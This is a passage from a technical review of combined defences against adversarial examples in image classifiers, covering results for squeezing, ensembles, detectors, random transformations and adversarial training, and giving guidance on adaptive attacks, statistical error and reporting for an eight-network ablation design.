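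Pairing rounding with a median filter counters the perturbations that existing attacks produced, but others can survive both steps. If an attacker brightens a patch of neighbouring pixels enough to push them over a rounding threshold, rounding enlarges the change and the median filter leaves most of it in place.

He and colleagues computed gradients through the original image and the smoothed copy. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they only checked the rounded copy afterwards. Their attack beat the combined detector on every image in both datasets, with these average distortions:

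| Dataset | No defence | Rounding alone | Median filter alone | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination takes 23.3% more distortion than fooling rounding alone. Compared with no defence, rounding raises the required distortion by 2.48, the filter by 0.19, and the two together by 3.38. On this measure, the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 0.71. He and colleagues call the distortion required for the combination very small. That seems a little harsh, because this distance of 4.76 is equivalent to changing about 90 of the 784 pixels by half the brightness range.

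On CIFAR-10, fooling the combination takes 36% less distortion than fooling rounding alone. This is probably because the attack on rounding alone was poor, not because adding the filter weakened the defence. He and colleagues say the images that beat the combined detector get the same wrong label with and without squeezing. If so, each of them also fools a classifier that only rounds, so the smallest change that beats rounding on those images can't be larger than the change that beat the combination. The attack on rounding had no gradient for the rounding step, and they say it relied on the optimiser "stumbling across" images that stayed adversarial after rounding. The figure of 0.945 therefore probably overstates how well rounding works. A combination can look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the weak attack was on one part or on the whole.

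### Fooling every classifier at once

The second combination is an ensemble of specialists. For ten digits, it has one generalist classifier that covers all the digits and two specialists per digit, making 21 in total. One specialist covers the digits that attacks most often turn that digit into, and the other covers the remaining digits. The designers assumed that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists together, so disagreement between them would expose an adversarial image.

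He and colleagues picked a wrong digit at random for each image and added up the losses of all the classifiers that could output that digit. Minimising the sum pushes these classifiers towards the same mistake. The attack succeeded on every MNIST image, and the classifiers all agreed on the wrong digit. The average distortion was 2.50, which they report as 81.2% more than for a single classifier.

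The 81.2% probably exaggerates the gain. It is consistent with a baseline of 1.38, the figure for the undefended network in the squeezing tests, where the attack seems to have been free to cause any error, which is easier than forcing a particular wrong digit. On the 33 images where the random target was a digit often confused with the true one, the average distortion was 1.86, about 35% above 1.38. An attacker who could choose the easiest target would probably need a similar or smaller increase.

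### One attack on three detectors

Both of those defences came as planned combinations. For the third test, He and colleagues joined three detectors that different researchers had designed separately for spotting adversarial images:

- The image detector is a second network that learns to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones.
- The feature detector does the same, but takes the classifier's internal features as its input.
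- The density detector checks whether the features in the last hidden layer are typical of ordinary images.

The combined system rejects an image if any of the three objects. An attacker therefore has to cause a wrong label and satisfy all three detectors at once. He and colleagues turned this into an ordinary attack on one larger classifier. Each detector $j$ gives a score $D_j(x)$, which is positive when it objects. Let $D(x)$ be the highest of the three scores, and let $F(x)_i$ be the classifier's raw score for label $i$. The larger classifier has all the original labels plus one for "adversarial", with the score

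$$G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j F(x)_j$$

Suppose the highest label score is 5 and the detectors give −2, −0.5 and 0.2. The "adversarial" label then scores (1 + 0.2) × 5 = 6, which is higher than 5, so the system rejects the image. If the attacker lowers the third detector's score to −0.1, the "adversarial" label scores only (1 − 0.1) × 5 = 4.5 and the system accepts the image. Any attack that makes the larger classifier choose a wrong ordinary label therefore fools the original classifier and evades all three detectors.

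On CIFAR-10, this attack needed an average distortion of 0.18, about 60% more than the 0.11 needed against the network without detectors. Spread evenly over all the values in an image, these distortions are about 0.8/255 and 0.5/255, far below the usual budget of 8/255. The percentage compares three detectors with none, so it doesn't show how much the second and third added to the first. He et al. say that beating all three took little more distortion than beating the strongest one, but they don't give the separate figures needed to calculate an interaction.

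They do report how often images made to evade one detector also evaded another:

| Images made to evade | Evade the image detector | Evade the feature detector | Evade the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Feature detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector adds almost nothing to either of the other two detectors, because over 90% of the images that evade them also evade it. But only about a fifth of the images made to evade the density detector evade the others. A designer who tested the combination only with images made for the density detector would see it catch most of them, and might conclude that the detectors complement each other well.

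He et al. think this transfer explains why the combination adds so little. Transfer is probably only part of the explanation, since about half of the images made to evade either the image detector or the feature detector failed to evade the other. The joint attack still found images that evaded both with little extra distortion.

### Many random transformations at once

In 2019, Raff and colleagues introduced the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which combines many weak transformations, such as added noise, blurring, cropping and JPEG compression. It applies a random selection of them to each image in random order. They reported robust accuracy on ImageNet 24 times as high as that of earlier defences.

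Some of these transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained a small network to imitate each one and computed gradients through the imitations. Sitawarin and colleagues found that these networks were poor substitutes. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away. Cropping an image of 224 by 224 pixels can move its contents much further, so the network could not reproduce cropping. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during an attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. The gradient passes through several of these networks in a row, so one poor imitation can make it inaccurate.

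BaRT's original code was not public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All the attacks used 40 PGD steps with a budget of 16/255 and averaged gradients over random draws (EOT). They differed only in how they passed gradients through the transformations.

| How the attack handled the transformations | BaRT with 26 transformations | BaRT with only the 21 differentiable ones |
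|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Ignored them when computing the gradient | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Attacks that treated the transformations as doing nothing worked better than attacks that imitated them. With exact gradients, accuracy on the full version was less than half of that measured with the original method. The last row also shows that, without exact gradients, the five transformations gave almost no benefit, although they made the defence look different under weaker attacks.

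BaRT might have failed because Raff and colleagues chose the wrong transformations or strengths. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore built a version with only differentiable transformations and used an automatic search to tune how often each one occurred and how strong it was. They also averaged the network's predictions over several random draws. The tuned defence looked very good until they improved the attack:

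| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT attack | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

The improved attack still averages over random draws, but with less noise. It first averages the network's raw scores, then maximises the gap between the highest-scoring wrong label and the right one. It also gives less weight to gradients through the residual blocks than to those through the shortcut connections, and uses several kinds of momentum, which carry information from earlier steps into later ones. Accuracy on Imagenette under the attack was 51% without momentum and 23% with momentum but the old loss.

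AutoAttack was the weakest attack here, partly because it usually stops at the network's first error. A randomised network may classify the same image correctly on the next random draw, so the attacker needs an image that causes errors on most draws. On Imagenette, testing with AutoAttack alone would have overstated the defence's robust accuracy by about 79 points compared with the best attack.

### Adding adversarial training to random transformations

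Sitawarin and colleagues then trained the tuned defence on adversarial examples from their own attack. The results below compare this combination with the tuned defence alone and with two kinds of adversarial training without random transformations.

| Defence | Imagenette, no attack | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
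| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |

Adding adversarial training to the random transformations raises the score by 11.4 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Imagenette. The abstract's claim of a large gain therefore holds only on CIFAR-10, and only when compared with random transformations alone. The combination scores 4.0 points lower than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 28.4 points lower on Imagenette.

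The interactions with standard adversarial training are −33.9 points on CIFAR-10 and −34.8 on Imagenette. Ordinary overlap can't explain these, because the error rule predicts 61.7% for the combination on CIFAR-10 and 41.1% on Imagenette.

This is probably because random transformations interfere with training as well as with the test attack. An ordinary network needs only about ten PGD steps to produce strong training examples. Against random transformations, even the improved attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, and Sitawarin and colleagues had enough computing power for only 50 during training. The network therefore learned from weak adversarial examples, much as the plain CNN of Yan and colleagues learned to resist FGSM and then failed against PGD. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that a thousand steps per training example might produce a robust network,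 but this required too much computation for them to try.

The adversarial training in the combination was weaker than the adversarial training used alone, so this comparison isn't a clean test of whether the gains add up. It does reflect the choice a designer faces with limited computing power, and in that setting the random transformations made the results worse.

### A survey of more than 700 combinations

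*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs defences together automatically. The researchers examined 35 published defences, got 11 running in a shared system, and generated over 700 combinations from them. All the tests used CIFAR-10 and a small residual network. Most of the defences deal with other problems, such as leaks of private training data or theft of the model, but two are designed to resist adversarial examples. TRADES acts during training, while MagNet acts after training and cleans up the input using autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce ordinary images.

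Sharma and colleagues report that TRADES and MagNet together had higher robust accuracy than either alone. They call the improvement "severe", meaning a change of more than 5%, but give no accuracies, so the exact gain is unknown, as is whether the two defences' separate gains add up. They also don't name the attack or say that they adapted it to the combined defence.

This matters a great deal for a defence that cleans the input. If an attack computes its perturbations on the TRADES network alone, MagNet's autoencoder may remove part of each perturbation and appear to help. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can compute gradients through it too. Landseer's threat model takes the attacker's goals and abilities from the individual defences and assumes that combining threats creates no new class of attack. For two defences against the same threat, this assumption nearly rules out the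 joint attacks that He and colleagues used.

Another of their results casts doubt on the measurements. In two combinations of six defences, adding a fingerprinting tool or an explanation tool improved robust accuracy by more than 5%. The fingerprinting tool checks whether someone has copied a model, and the explanation tool estimates which parts of an image influenced an answer. Neither changes the network's answers, so neither should affect its robustness. The gains more plausibly came from differences between training runs or some detail of the test procedure, which could also explain a gain just above the 5% threshold for TRADES and MagNet.

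### Predicting which defences conflict

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tried to predict the outcome without running the combination. Their method, Def\Con, asks up to three questions about two defences that a designer applies in order:

1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If so, they conflict if the second changes the whole model or all the training data, because it may override the first. Otherwise they are compatible.
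2. If they act at different stages, does the first depend on a weakness in the model? If not, they are compatible.
3. If it does, does the second defence remove that weakness? If so, they conflict.

Some watermarks use a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give a chosen answer, so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. A later defence that removes backdoors will also remove these watermarks.

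The method predicts no conflict when TRADES is followed by MagNet, because they act at different stages and TRADES doesn't depend on a weakness. That agrees with the Landseer result, but Duddu and colleagues never tested a pair like this. They left out pairs with the same aim, as well as defences that process the input after training, which they considered not robust.

Def\Con predicted 27 of 30 new pairs correctly, but always answering "no conflict" would have given 22 correct predictions. It identified five of the eight conflicts, all involving a watermark that a backdoor defence damaged. It missed the one conflict among the three pairs that included adversarial training.

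For that pair, Duddu and colleagues trained a network with TRADES and then pruned it, removing some of its parameters to weaken backdoors. They attacked it with several versions of AutoAttack, tuned the attacks for each combination and kept the most damaging result. They used the same attack budget throughout and averaged the figures over five runs.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, no defence | TRADES | TRADES, then pruning |
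|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 8.0% | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| UTKFace (photographs of faces) | 0.0% | 37.4% | 0.0% |

Pruning lowered robust accuracy by 30.6 points on the clothing pictures and to zero on the faces. Changing the strength of TRADES and the amount of pruning didn't solve the problem. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the parameters involved in backdoors overlap with those that adversarial training relies on. Accuracy on clean images returned to about the undefended network's level (90.4% and 80.3%), which fits the idea that pruning undid much of what adversarial training had changed.

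Their tests also give a rough idea of how much robust accuracy can vary without any real improvement in the defence. With an explanation tool added to TRADES, robust accuracy rose from 76.6% to 79.0% on the clothing pictures and from 37.4% to 39.3% on the faces. The tool doesn't change the network, so these two-point rises probably come from the training runs or the attack. Several of the gains that researchers have claimed for combined defences are about the same size.

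Of the pairs that Yan and colleagues tested, Def\Con would probably classify TisODE and input randomisation as compatible, because TisODE acts during training and randomisation acts on the input afterwards. It would classify TisODE and denoising as conflicting, because both change the whole model during training. The prediction of conflict assumes that a designer applies one change after the other, but Yan and colleagues trained both modules together, and the pair beat either module alone in their tests. The prediction of compatibility may be correct but of little use, because two defences can be compatible even when one of them contributes nothing.

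### Which combinations held up

The table compares each combination with its better part alone, and includes the adversarially trained denoising network of Xie and colleagues.

| Combination | Attack | Result against the better part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding and median filter, MNIST | Designed for the pair | 23.3% more distortion needed |
| Rounding and median filter, CIFAR-10 | Designed for the pair | 36% less distortion needed, probably because of a weak attack on rounding |
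| Random transformations and adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Designed for random transformations | 4.0 points lower |
| Random transformations and adversarial training, Imagenette | Designed for random transformations | 28.4 points lower |
| TRADES and pruning, Fashion-MNIST | AutoAttack, tuned for the pair | 30.6 points lower |
| TRADES and MagNet, CIFAR-10 | Not named | More than 5% higher |
| Adversarial training and denoising, ImageNet | PGD, 2,000 steps, through the filter | 3.4 points higher |

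Only the last row shows a gain in accuracy under a strong attack that accounted for the added module. The denoising filter was part of the network throughout adversarial training and has ordinary gradients and no randomness, so the training attack could find the combined network's weaknesses and training could correct them. Pruning came after adversarial training and damaged its result. Random transformations were present during training but made the training attack too weak. Most of the test-time modules that Croce and colleagues added to already trained robust networks also lowered the networks' accuracy.

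These few cases suggest that a module is more likely to add to adversarial training if it is present from the start of training and the training attack can get useful gradients through it. By that standard, TisODE and the denoising filter are better candidates than input randomisation, since an attacker can compute exact gradients through both. An untuned random resizing layer might interfere less with training than a long series of random transformations, because it takes far fewer attack steps to defeat. But if it barely hinders the training attack, it will also give little protection against a real one.

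## How should a combined model be attacked and reported?

A researcher could answer most of the open questions about the three modules with eight small networks. On digits, the main attack would take about a day on one graphics processor. Making sure the attack works on every network is harder, because settings that are adequate for one combination can be far too weak for another.

### Eight networks, trained in two ways

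Each module can be on or off, which gives eight networks. They should share the same training data, schedule and random seeds, and have nearly equal numbers of parameters. Deleting a module can change other things too, so each one needs a neutral replacement:

- In place of TisODE, use a residual block that applies the same layers ten times with shared weights. If the replacement applied them only once, part of TisODE's measured gain would come from the repetition.
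- In place of random resizing and padding, put every image at one fixed size and position in the same frame.
- In place of the denoising filter, keep the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection, and leave out only the averaging. With 64 channels the convolution has 4,096 weights, about 3% of an MNIST network of the size Yan and colleagues used.

It would help to include two more reference networks, an ordinary CNN to measure the total benefit over a conventional design and a network with a plain ODE block to measure how much the TisODE changes add.

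With all eight networks, a researcher can measure each pair's interaction both with and without the third module. Write $O$ for TisODE, $D$ for denoising and $R$ for randomisation. The interaction between TisODE and denoising is

$$a_{OD} - a_O - a_D + a_0$$

without randomisation, and

$$a_{ODR} - a_{OR} - a_{DR} + a_R$$

with it. The second value minus the first is the three-way interaction, which no experiment on pairs can measure.

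The researcher should train every model in the set twice, once on clean images and once with adversarial training. The adversarially trained set matters more to a designer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, although it lowers clean accuracy and scales poorly to large models. Adding random noise to the training images is a further defence, so it should be tested in a separate experiment.

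The training attack also has to suit the modules. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the training attack didn't reliably find adversarial examples. For example, thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers trained with an attack made for it and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30% with a better attack, below the 47% they list for adversarial training alone. After training, a researcher should therefore compare accuracy under the training attack with accuracy under the full test attack. A gap as large as the 50 points here means the training attack was too weak.

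### Gradients through each module

The attack has to treat each of the eight networks as its own target and include every module when it computes gradients.

An attack on TisODE should use the gradient of the Euler steps the model runs, not of the equation they approximate. Ten Euler steps are ten layers with the same weights, so ordinary software can differentiate through them. Some neural ODE software instead computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time, which can give a different result. For $dz/dt = -5z$, ten steps of 0.1 multiply a small change in the starting value by $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, while the exact equation multiplies it by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. In a state with thousands of features, such errors can give the wrong features the most weight.

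To check whether the direct attack's gradient is misleading, the researcher can copy the trained weights into a network with a different solver and compute perturbations on the copy. The second solver can take 20 steps of 0.05 or use a more accurate method such as fourth-order Runge–Kutta. If the perturbations fool the original network on many images that the direct attack missed, the direct gradient was misleading.

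To attack randomisation, the researcher averages gradients over random draws (EOT). On small images, the attack can compute this average exactly, as with the 29 resizing patterns estimated earlier for MNIST digits. The patterns aren't equally likely, because the network draws the size first and then the position. Each of the 16 positions at the smallest size has a probability of 1/48, each of the nine at the middle size 1/27, and each of the four at the largest 1/12. On larger images, the researcher can start with one draw per step and increase the number until accuracy stops falling.

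The dot-product denoising filter has an exact gradient, but an implementation can easily omit part of it because the features appear both as the values to average and in the averaging weights. In the earlier example, where every position holds the number 2 and the filter's output is multiplied by a quarter, a small change shared by all positions grows fourfold. If the software treats the averaging weights as constants, it computes only twofold growth. A researcher can catch this error by changing the input slightly and comparing the change in the output with the change calculated from the gradient.

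### BPDA for parts without a useful gradient

Some operations have no useful gradient. If a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to a pixel usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attack runs the real operation $g$ when it computes the network's output, but uses a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. If $g(x)$ stays close to $x$, the simplest substitute leaves the image unchanged:

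$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

Suppose a defence rounds pixels to the nearest 0.1, so a pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5. The correct label's score falls by 2 for each unit the rounded pixel falls. The true gradient is zero, but BPDA gives 2, so the attack keeps lowering the pixel. Once the pixel drops below 0.45, it rounds to 0.4 and the score falls by 0.2.

This was enough to defeat PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model before classification. BPDA cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust. They stress that the substitute should be used only to compute gradients. When they also used it to compute the output, the attack became far weaker, and it failed completely against PixelDefend. BPDA often needs more steps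 than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

An attacker doesn't need BPDA against the usual form of any of the three modules, but does need it if the software rounds resized pixels to whole brightness steps. BPDA may also help if the ODE solver adjusts its step sizes as it runs. The attacker could then compute the output with the adaptive solver and the gradients with a fixed-step one. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a library of attacks, includes a BPDA wrapper that needs one line of code when the substitute leaves the image unchanged.

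BPDA can also test whether a network masks its gradients. If the exact gradient is useful, BPDA's approximation shouldn't give a stronger attack. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used this check on networks that imitate how eyes sample a scene. The exact gradient always gave the stronger attack, though the test covered only two images.

### Several losses and several attacks

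Even exact gradients can be useless if the attack maximises the wrong loss. If a network gives three labels raw scores of 10, 4 and 2, and the first label is correct, the second has a probability of about 0.25% and cross-entropy still has a small gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces that probability to about $e^{-600}$. A computer rounds this to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero.

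Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, propose a loss that ignores such scaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

$z_y$ is the raw score of the right label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the DLR loss is $-(10-4)/(10-2) = -0.75$ both before and after scaling. The choice of loss can decide the result. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a strong form of PGD was 89.5% with cross-entropy and 0.0% with a version of DLR aimed at particular wrong labels.

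The same paper introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD with cross-entropy. APGD starts with large steps and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best image so far.
2. APGD with DLR, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
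4. Square, which tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and keeps those that help. It needs no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This rule matters most when the attacks succeed on different images. For one CIFAR-10 network, whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, the four attacks individually left accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%, but only 18.5% of images were still classified correctly under every attack.

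Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. For all but one, it found lower accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 points. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences. The MNIST results are relevant here because Yan and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD. On all nine MNIST networks, with a budget of 0.3, the gradient-free Square attack reduced accuracy at least as much as either version of APGD. Testing with gradient attacks alone may therefore overstate robustness on this dataset, even for well-trained networks.

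For randomised networks, AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each APGD step, and Square accepts a change only if it helps the attack on average over 20 predictions. The randomised version omits FAB because FAB's images lie so close to the boundary between labels that, with a new random draw, the network often classifies them correctly again. Even this version may be too weak. On the tuned random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tested, AutoAttack with averaging left accuracy far higher than their own attack did.

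The researcher should add transfer attacks from simpler networks. There are 16 networks per seed (eight combinations, each trained in two ways), and each can be tested on the images made to fool the other 15. Carlini and colleagues recommend images that the source network mislabels with high confidence, because they transfer better, so the attack should perturb every image and run for all its steps. SODEF's apparent gain became a small loss when Croce and colleagues attacked it this way.

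*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* warns against treating any such list as complete. It broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks that their designers considered adaptive. Many of the designers had reused an attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests that view by measuring how well language models can write attacks on published image defences without help. Such an attack would be a useful addition, because anyone can verify a successful adversarial image by running the network on it. If the language model finds no such image, that is much weaker evidence about the defence, because the attack may be poor.

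### Scoring a network that gives random answers

A randomised network can label the same attacked image correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next, so "every attack fails" needs a more precise definition. Let $c_{i,a}$ be the probability that the network correctly labels the version of image $i$ that attack $a$ produced. For $n$ test images,

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c_{i,a}$$

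The set of attacks should include leaving the image unchanged, so that errors on clean images also count. For a network without randomness, every $c_{i,a}$ is 0 or 1, and the formula gives the share of images classified correctly under every attack. The result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it covers only the attacks tried.

Estimating these probabilities from a few draws makes the network look weaker than it is. Suppose ten attacks each produce an image that the network still labels correctly on 90% of draws. If the researcher tries each image once, there is a 65% chance that the network mislabels at least one, although the true worst-case probability of a correct label is 90%. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the most damaging image with one set of draws and scoring it with a new set. With only 29 patterns, the researcher can calculate the probabilities exactly.

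When Athalye and colleagues attacked random resizing, they counted an attack as successful only if the network gave ten wrong answers out of ten. That rule works for proving that a defence fails. In a comparison it would favour the randomised networks, because an image that fools the network on nine draws out of ten would usually count as a failed attack.

### Signs of a failed attack

Most of the checks below come from Carlini and colleagues, with some from Athalye and colleagues.

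| Check | Result if the attack works |
|---|---|
| Let every pixel take any value | Accuracy falls to 0% |
| Let every pixel change by half the brightness range | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing or below |
| Raise the budget in stages | Accuracy never rises |
| Compare PGD with FGSM at the same budget | PGD leaves lower accuracy |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy barely changes |
| Compare gradient attacks with Square, image by image | Square alone fools very few images |
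| Try 10,000 or more random perturbations per image | They fool almost no images that the attack missed |
| Fix the resizing pattern | The attack succeeds about as often as without randomisation |

The published result for the adversarially trained TisODE network fails one of these checks, because the network still scored 66.5% under FGSM, far above chance, with a budget of half the brightness range. The randomised CNN on SVHN narrowly passes the comparison of PGD with FGSM. PGD left its accuracy 1.3 points lower than FGSM did, compared with a gap of 11.3 points for the plain CNN.

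Step counts need the most care, because some networks take more steps to attack than others. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 usually converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but they mention one case that needed a million. A researcher who gives all eight networks the same 100 steps may test the plain network thoroughly and the randomised ones poorly. It would be fairer to keep doubling the steps on each network until a doubling lowers its accuracy by less than half a point. If each measured accuracy is then still up to half a point too high, the estimated interaction is wrong by at most one point in either direction.

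A plot of accuracy against perturbation budget shows several of these problems at once. FAB and similar attacks find the smallest successful change to each image, so one run covers every budget and the plot takes little compute. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses groups of such attacks to evaluate robustness.

Carlini and colleagues warn that an evaluation can pass every check on their list even though the defence doesn't work. Some of the strongest defences don't satisfy every check.

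### A network with a planted weakness

The checks above look for symptoms of a failed attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly by running it on a network that certainly has an adversarial example. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image, well inside the budget, and one or more copies that use the whole budget.
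2. Run all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, one for the original and the slightly altered copies and the other for the copies at the edge of the budget. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network, starting from the clean image.

Each copy at the edge is an adversarial example by construction, so a good attack should find one like it. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try about as many random perturbations as the attack had queries, and if this random search does nearly as well, the test was too easy. The researcher can make it harder by adding more slightly altered copies or moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the planted example.

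The test flagged the original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences. In one, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, so the network behaved differently during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less.

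Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. In one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, the attack pushed the network away from its predicted label instead of the true one, so it corrected the network's mistake on some misclassified images. The test could not detect this flaw because its two-label network makes no mistakes before the attack.

A researcher could run the test on all eight networks with two adjustments. The DLR loss needs at least three labels, so the attack on the modified network has to use the difference between the raw scores instead. For the randomised networks, the new last layer should separate the copies under all 29 resizing patterns, because otherwise the planted example might work under only a few of them. Zimmermann and colleagues expect unusual defences to need their own versions of the test.

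### How much computation and how many images

With 100 attack steps, 20 random draws per step and 10 Euler steps per draw, attacking one image takes

$$100 \times 20 \times 10 = 20{,}000$$

evaluations of the ODE function $f$ per restart, each with a backward pass for the gradient. Without randomisation, the same attack takes 1,000. Using all 29 patterns on a digit takes 29,000.

Four of the eight networks in the design need 29,000 evaluations per image and the other four need 1,000, or 120,000 in total. Two kinds of training and five restarts raise this to 1.2 million, so attacking 10,000 images takes 12 billion evaluations. If $f$ consists of two 3×3 convolutions with 64 channels, that is roughly $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, or about a day on a graphics processor that sustains $10^{13}$ per second. The other attacks would add to this, but a small research group should still be able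 to run them all. ImageNet would require far more computation.

The number of images determines how precisely the researcher can measure an interaction. An accuracy near 50% on 1,000 images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

An interaction combines four accuracies. If each is measured on different images, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a single accuracy, about 3.2 points, and rises to 4.5 points for a three-way interaction, which combines eight. With 10,000 images, these errors fall to 1.0 and 1.4 points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack, cites the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, and attacks 1,024 images per network, a reasonable number for one accuracy but rather small for an interaction.

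Testing all the networks on the same images usually reduces the standard error of the interaction, because some images are easy or hard for every network. The researcher can calculate an interaction for each image by scoring each network 1 if it classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 if not. If the interaction is 0 on 80% of images, −1 on 15% and +1 on 5%, its mean is −10 points, and with 1,000 images the standard error is 1.4 points instead of 3.2.

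More images don't reduce the variation between training runs. If an interaction varies by 4 points between runs, averaging over three runs leaves a standard error of 2.3 points however many images the researcher attacks. The table compares three plans, using the per-image figures from the example:

| Training runs per network | Images | Error from images | Error from training | Approximate 95% interval |
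|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The same 1,000 for every run | 1.4 | 2.3 | ±5.3 |
| 3 | The same 10,000 for every run | 0.4 | 2.3 | ±4.6 |
| 20 | 500 different ones for each run | 0.4 | 0.9 | ±2.0 |

The last plan attacks 10,000 images per combination, a third as many as the second, but has less than half the uncertainty. It requires training 320 networks, but each is small. The intervals for three runs are too narrow, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs.

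### A template for the results

For each attack, a report should give the budget, the loss, and the number of steps, draws and restarts, because missing settings make the existing results for these modules hard to judge. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the code and trained networks, so that others can try attacks the designers didn't consider.

The main table needs one row per network, with accuracies over all test images. The results below are invented and show one set of adversarially trained networks:

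| Network | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Time per image (CNN = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN (reference) | 89.8% | 37% | 1.0 |
| No modules | 90.0% | 40% | 4.0 |
| TisODE | 90.4% | 44% | 4.0 |
| Denoising | 90.2% | 43% | 4.1 |
| Randomisation | 88.9% | 41% | 4.0 |
| TisODE + denoising | 90.5% | 46% | 4.1 |
| TisODE + randomisation | 89.3% | 45% | 4.0 |
| Denoising + randomisation | 89.0% | 43% | 4.1 |
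| All three | 89.4% | 46% | 4.1 |

The table should include the time per image because a designer could use the same amount of computation to run a larger network. If a randomised network averages its outputs over several draws, its computation increases in proportion to the number of draws.

A second table gives the interactions and the comparison with the best smaller combination. The intervals assume 20 training runs with 500 images each:

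| Comparison | Points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TisODE and denoising, randomisation off | −1 | −3 to +1 |
| TisODE and randomisation, denoising off | 0 | −2 to +2 |
| Denoising and randomisation, TisODE off | −1 | −3 to +1 |
| Three-way interaction | 0 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| All three, minus the sum of the separate gains | −2 | −4.8 to +0.8 |
| All three, minus TisODE + denoising | 0 | −1.4 to +1.4 |

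In this invented case, the gains are consistent with simple addition. The last row is more useful to a designer because it shows the effect of adding randomisation to the other two modules. Worst-case accuracy changes by at most about 1.4 points either way and clean accuracy falls by 1.1 points, so the designer would probably leave randomisation out.
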